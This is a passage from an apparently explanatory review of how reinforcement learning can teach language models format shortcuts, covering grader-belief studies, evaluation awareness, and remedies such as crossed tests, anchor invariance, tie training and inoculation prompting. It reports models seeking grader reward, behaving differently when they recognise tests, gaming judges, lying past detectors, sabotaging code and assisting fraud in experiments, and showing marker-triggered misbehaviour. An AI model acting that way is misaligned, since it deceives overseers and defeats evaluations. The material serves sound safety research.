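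Transfer to other workflows was less consistent. When the agent also had to follow changing permissions for an outside vendor, the original model safely completed 27 of 64 attempts and the model trained on task reward safely completed 29. Shen also set the evidence-renewal task in four industries. Training on task reward lowered safe completion in warehousing, finance and manufacturing but raised it slightly in public services, from 13 to 16 of 48 attempts. All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters.

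A format shortcut transfers badly when the new layout lacks its cue. Exceeding an allowance to get more done doesn't depend on a particular layout, and is still rewarded wherever permission doesn't affect scoring. That may explain why these violations spread to new descriptions of the same task more readily than a habit tied to one header would.

### Developers' reports on test-like settings

If a finished model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use, it may not have learned the difference from reinforcement learning. Measuring the same model at several points in training gives stronger evidence. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this by testing whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

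Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second does. If the first uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

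The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap on one programming feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

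These results come from one training run, but they are more direct evidence that reinforcement learning is a cause than a comparison of finished models could be. The cue here is the model's belief about the grader, and a test-like layout could affect behaviour by changing that belief. Højmark and colleagues note that an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one can look identical while being graded, which makes them tied policies in training.

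Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, concludes that the model's internal recognition of evaluations "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the related internal features, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic suspects that the mechanism is fairly benign and that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Højmark and colleagues also cite the system card for the newer Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Neither finding shows that the model learned to recognise format specifically.

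Other reports describe behaviour without tracing it through training, so they can establish that a failure occurs but not which stage of training produced it. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) relays a warning from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) documents frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud as agents in experimental scenarios.

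Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models on a test of respecting warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

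The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% where they thought the test measured whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. A model that mistook a warning for such an instruction would have had a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models are a small sample.

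## How to detect a format shortcut and how to prevent one

A crossed test varies the layout independently of the condition that should determine the behaviour. It can therefore show whether the layout caused a gap in behaviour, which an ordinary comparison of chat tests with agentic tasks can't do.

### The crossed test

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that all the dangerous requests in training were chat messages and all the harmless ones were tasks with tools. For a crossed test, the developers write every test request in both formats, which gives four combinations, two of them absent from training. For each combination, they record how often the trained model refuses, how often it complies, and how often it does neither, for instance because it sends a malformed tool call.

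The next table gives invented results for three hypothetical models. Each cell lists the percentages of refusals, completed requests and other responses, in that order.

| Model | Request | Tool layout | Chat layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the danger (intended rule) | Dangerous | 94 / 5 / 1 | 97 / 2 / 1 (trained) |
| | Harmless | 2 / 96 / 2 (trained) | 5 / 93 / 2 |
| Follows the layout (format shortcut) | Dangerous | 6 / 92 / 2 | 97 / 2 / 1 (trained) |
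| | Harmless | 2 / 96 / 2 (trained) | 93 / 5 / 2 |
| Loses its ability outside training | Dangerous | 30 / 10 / 60 | 97 / 2 / 1 (trained) |
| | Harmless | 2 / 96 / 2 (trained) | 30 / 10 / 60 |

The model that responds to danger handles a given request almost the same way in both layouts. When the model responds to layout instead, its behaviour is almost the same for dangerous and harmless requests that share a layout. The model that loses its ability mostly produces confused output when given new combinations of danger and layout.

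A test set in the training format can't distinguish the three models, because it contains only the trained combinations, on which their results are identical. A larger test set would only measure those results more precisely. Testing on requests kept out of training doesn't help either, because the dangerous ones are still chat messages.

Marking responses only as right or wrong would make it hard to distinguish the format shortcut from lost ability, since a model with either problem does badly in the new combinations. Averages can also mislead. In the model that follows the danger, moving from a harmless to a dangerous request raises the refusal rate by an average of 92 percentage points, and moving from tools to chat raises it by 3. In the model that follows the layout, the figures are 4 and 91. In the model that loses its ability, both are 47.5, but they would also be 47.5 in a competent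 model that refused 97% of dangerous chat messages and 2% of everything else. Distinguishing these last two models requires a separate refusal rate for harmless and dangerous requests in each format.

The developers should run the same test before reinforcement learning, since a model may already refuse more often in one layout. They should also check the results for individual questions. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on the insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples, it still gave a few misaligned answers with the Python template, mostly to two of the eight questions.

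A crossed test can find only the cues that somebody thought to vary.

### Counterexamples and more formats

Developers who add the missing combinations to the training prompts need both dangerous tool tasks and harmless chat messages. If they add only dangerous tool tasks, a policy that refuses every harmless chat message can still earn full reward.

The share of examples needed depends on the cue. It ranged from none to half in the GPT-2 experiments by Cruz and colleagues. The main difficulty is that somebody has to notice the correlation and then build and score the missing tasks, which is harder for tool environments than for chat messages.

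Training on many layouts takes less foresight. In the earlier linear example, a new layout that shares no detectable feature with the old ones has no learned weight, so only the intended feature affects the response. After the model trains on one pair of layouts until it earns 98.2% of the reward, the intended feature contributes 0.8 to the logit, and the model refuses a dangerous request in a new layout 69% of the time. After it trains on 20 pairs to the same reward, the feature contributes 3.3, and the refusal rate is 97%.

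Results on real models are more mixed. Varied wording helped in several, but not all, of the supervised experiments in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Anthropic's more diverse safety training varied other things besides layout, so it doesn't isolate the effect of varying layout.

### Requiring consistency across surface forms

Invariance training changes the objective to penalise a policy when its success depends on how a request is worded or laid out. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained on groups of prompts that expressed the same request. Each group contained "anchors", such as multiple-choice questions, whose answers a program could check. It also contained open-ended versions, some in common jailbreak wrappers, for which a language model judged the responses.

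Let Rₐ and Rₒ be the average reward on the anchors and the open versions with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. A simple way to encourage consistency is to minimise

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. But training can also close the gap by making the model worse on the anchors. The slope of this expression with respect to Rₐ is ½ − (λ/2)(Rₒ − Rₐ), which is negative when λ is greater than 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ). If the model averages a reward of 0.9 on the anchors and 0.5 on the open versions, any λ above 2.5 favours worse performance on the anchors, as long as the parameters allow one to change without the other.

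The method that Wang and colleagues propose, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the penalty

λ(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])².

The stop-gradient symbol, sg, tells the training program to treat Rₐ as a constant, so the penalty acts only on the open versions. It strengthens their training when they earn less than the anchors and works against it when they earn more. Wang and colleagues take higher rewards on the open versions as a sign that the model is gaming the judge. This interpretation is reasonable only if the two kinds of prompt are similarly difficult and use comparable reward scales. The penalty also compares only average rewards, so a model could satisfy it and still behave differently in each form.

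The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They tested it on new versions of the prompts, which came from different generating models and procedures. In the table, "consistency" is the share of groups in which the model got every version right:

| Training | Safety, single prompts | Safety, consistency | Moral, consistency | Mathematics, consistency |
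|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with the simple penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

All three runs used the same groups of prompts, so variety alone had not made the plain GRPO model consistent. The benefit was less reliable in mathematics. There, AIR barely changed consistency on versions similar to those in training, and with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, AIR lowered consistency on the new versions from 54.9% to 51.3%.

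A low consistency score doesn't prove that a model follows format. GPT-5.2 got 85% of single safety prompts right but only 26% of the groups. Eight independent attempts, each with an 85% chance of success, would all succeed about 27% of the time, even if the errors had nothing to do with wording.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the safety judge with a program that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO earned almost perfect reward, but a stronger judge rated its answers poorly. The model trained with AIR also learned to earn this reward, but the stronger judge rated its answers much safer.

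The main drawback is that every request needs at least one version with a checkable answer. The results are encouraging for wordings absent from training, but they provide little evidence about new layouts such as tool tasks. The training reward required every response to use the same tags for thinking and answering. The safety prompts also came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the safety scores don't show whether the model refuses harmless requests in the same wrappers.

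### Ties in preference data

A reward model or a language model can learn from preference data to favour a layout, as has happened with lists and bold text. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose tie training in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. This method adds pairs of equally good responses, called ties, to the data and picks the "winner" of each pair at random.

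To see why random labels help, suppose a model scores a response with a list 2 points higher than an equally good one without it. DPO's loss is −log σ(m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's, with the scaling factor β included. The loss is 0.13 when the label prefers the list and 2.13 when it doesn't. Random labels make each case equally likely, so the average loss is 1.13. If the two scores were equal, the loss would always be 0.69. Training therefore reduces the weight on whatever distinguishes the two responses. It doesn't directly change the weight on quality, because the responses are equally good.

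The theory covers models whose scores are weighted sums of features, in a regime where the differences between scores are small. With one feature for quality, c, and one surface feature, s, it gives the change in the surface feature's weight as

θₛ = (2/β)(v_c μₛ − k μ_c)/(v_c vₛ − k²).

Here μ_c and μₛ are the average differences between the winner and the loser in the two features, v_c and vₛ are the average squares of these differences, and k is the average of the product of the two differences.

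Moya and colleagues prove that the surface feature "generically" gains a nonzero weight if μₛ or k is nonzero (Theorem 4.1). The word "generically" matters because the two terms in the numerator can cancel. To first order, they cancel when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality. A correlation between lists and quality is then not enough to give lists any weight. Lists gain weight when they help predict the labels beyond what the quality feature already predicts.

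As an invented example, let v_c = vₛ = 1, k = 0.5, μ_c = 0.4 and μₛ = 0.3. In units of 2/β, training adds 0.33 to the weight on quality and 0.13 to the weight on the surface feature. If ties make up 30% of the data and their average squared difference in the surface feature is 4, the weight on quality rises to 0.38 and the weight on the surface feature falls to 0.04. Moya and colleagues also prove that more of the original data can't remove the error that arises when the correlation changes in deployment (Theorem 5.3).

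They tested the method on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age, the lobby's size and the number of employees did not. In training, these irrelevant details correlated closely with quality. The ties, 30% of the training mixture, were pairs of nearly equal quality with strongly contrasting irrelevant details. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel:

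| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The model with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. If it still relied on the irrelevant details in the direction it had learned, the reversed case should have been the hardest, so the test sets may also differ in difficulty. Ties with less contrast between the irrelevant details helped less but still raised accuracy in the reversed case to 77%.

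Tie training can reduce the weight on a surface feature that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied responses differ in it. Finding equally good responses without using a judge that shares the bias is difficult, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem. They tested the method only with DPO, so its effect on later reinforcement learning is unknown.

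The method suits response formats better than prompt formats. Both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same prompt, so a header in the prompt cannot distinguish them. A refusal and a helpful answer to the same dangerous request also cannot form a tie, because one is better than the other.

### A different starting model

Developers can also change the habits a model has before reinforcement learning. Training it first on examples of the intended rule could reverse the outcome, as a strong initial habit of responding to danger did in the linear example. In a completely new layout, a model with that habit would refuse 96% of the time.

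Barzdukas and colleagues could have tested this remedy directly by repeating their year-label experiment with the initial shares of the policies swapped, but they didn't. The extra examples also have to include both dangerous and harmless requests in each layout. If every example of refusal is a chat message, training on the extra examples may strengthen the shortcut instead.

### Inoculation prompting

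Inoculation prompting means adding a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and removing it afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model later showed both traits in unrelated conversations. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered almost entirely in English. It still often used capitals, though less often than when trained without the prompt.

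Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt works because it makes the trait less surprising. In supervised training, the push on a response's logit is 1 − p, where p is the response's current probability. If the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. "Always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when asked" fit the training data equally well, but the model already speaks Spanish when asked, so it has little left to learn.

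A two-stage experiment supports this account. The researchers first taught a Qwen model to associate an invented persona with a trait, then used the persona's name as the inoculation prompt. The prompt worked only after the model had learned the association.

They also tested the method on emergent misalignment. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced general misbehaviour after training on three datasets, including insecure code, while the models kept the narrow behaviour in the data. With insecure code, neither a meaningless string of characters nor a prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors had this effect.

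In another experiment, half of 12,000 coding examples had a special marker in the prompt and insecure code, and the other half had neither. Ordinary training produced a model that misbehaved when the marker was present. Training with an inoculation prompt largely removed this effect. The prompt described an assistant that is malicious only when "an unusual token" appears, but it didn't name the marker or identify the affected examples. Developers may be able to counter a cue they haven't identified if they can guess what kind of behaviour it triggers.

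These experiments used supervised training. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to misbehave also changes which responses the model samples, so it can make the unwanted behaviour more common during training. But Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments.

### Recontextualization

Recontextualization generates a response with one prompt and trains the model on it with another. For example, the model might answer a request that comes with an instruction to be honest. The model is then trained on that answer paired with the same request without the instruction. If x₁ is the prompt that discourages misbehaviour and x₂ is the more permissive one, the model samples y from π(y | x₁), but the update raises or lowers π(y | x₂). The aim is to make good behaviour likely even when the prompt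 doesn't ask for it.

Recontextualization was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained using GRPO and a reward model that favoured lies a detector had missed. The method involved generating responses with an honesty instruction, then training the model on them without that instruction. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, this reduced deception and gave a higher true reward than ordinary training, but with a stronger detector the true reward was lower than with ordinary training. Because the responses are generated from a different prompt than the one used in the update, learning can be less efficient and the model may become less likely to follow instructions.

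Developers could apply the same idea to layouts by taking a refusal that the model wrote in chat and training the model to give it in response to the same request in a tool layout. The published tests changed instructions, not layouts, so they don't show whether this would work or extend to a third layout.

### When the remedy creates another cue

Inoculation prompting deliberately makes a behaviour depend on the training prompt, which is also how a format shortcut works. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that part of the method's apparent success comes from this dependence and would occur with any fixed prompt. In some experiments, a sentence about an unrelated fact suppressed the unwanted trait nearly as well as an inoculation prompt. But irrelevant prompts were ineffective in the insecure-code test by Tan and colleagues, so the size of the effect seems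 to depend on the model and the data.

A fixed inoculation prompt can also suppress traits that the developers want. In the post's reward-hacking experiment, varying the prompt's wording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. If the prompt describes exactly what the training data teaches, the model has almost nothing to learn, so a lack of unwanted behaviour afterwards may only mean that training had little effect.

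The post recommends controls for separating these explanations, such as training another model with an irrelevant fixed prompt. It also recommends using a different system prompt for each of the ordinary training run, the inoculated run and the test. Otherwise, the ordinary model may be tested with the prompt it was trained with while the inoculated model is tested with an unfamiliar one, which makes the inoculation look more effective than it is.

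An unfamiliar prompt can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With the persona's answer markers but no system prompt, seven of the ten trained models gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% without inoculation. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90% across training runs, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. After inoculation with a different prompt,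 about a well-known person from the 20th century, only very similar wording brought the persona back.
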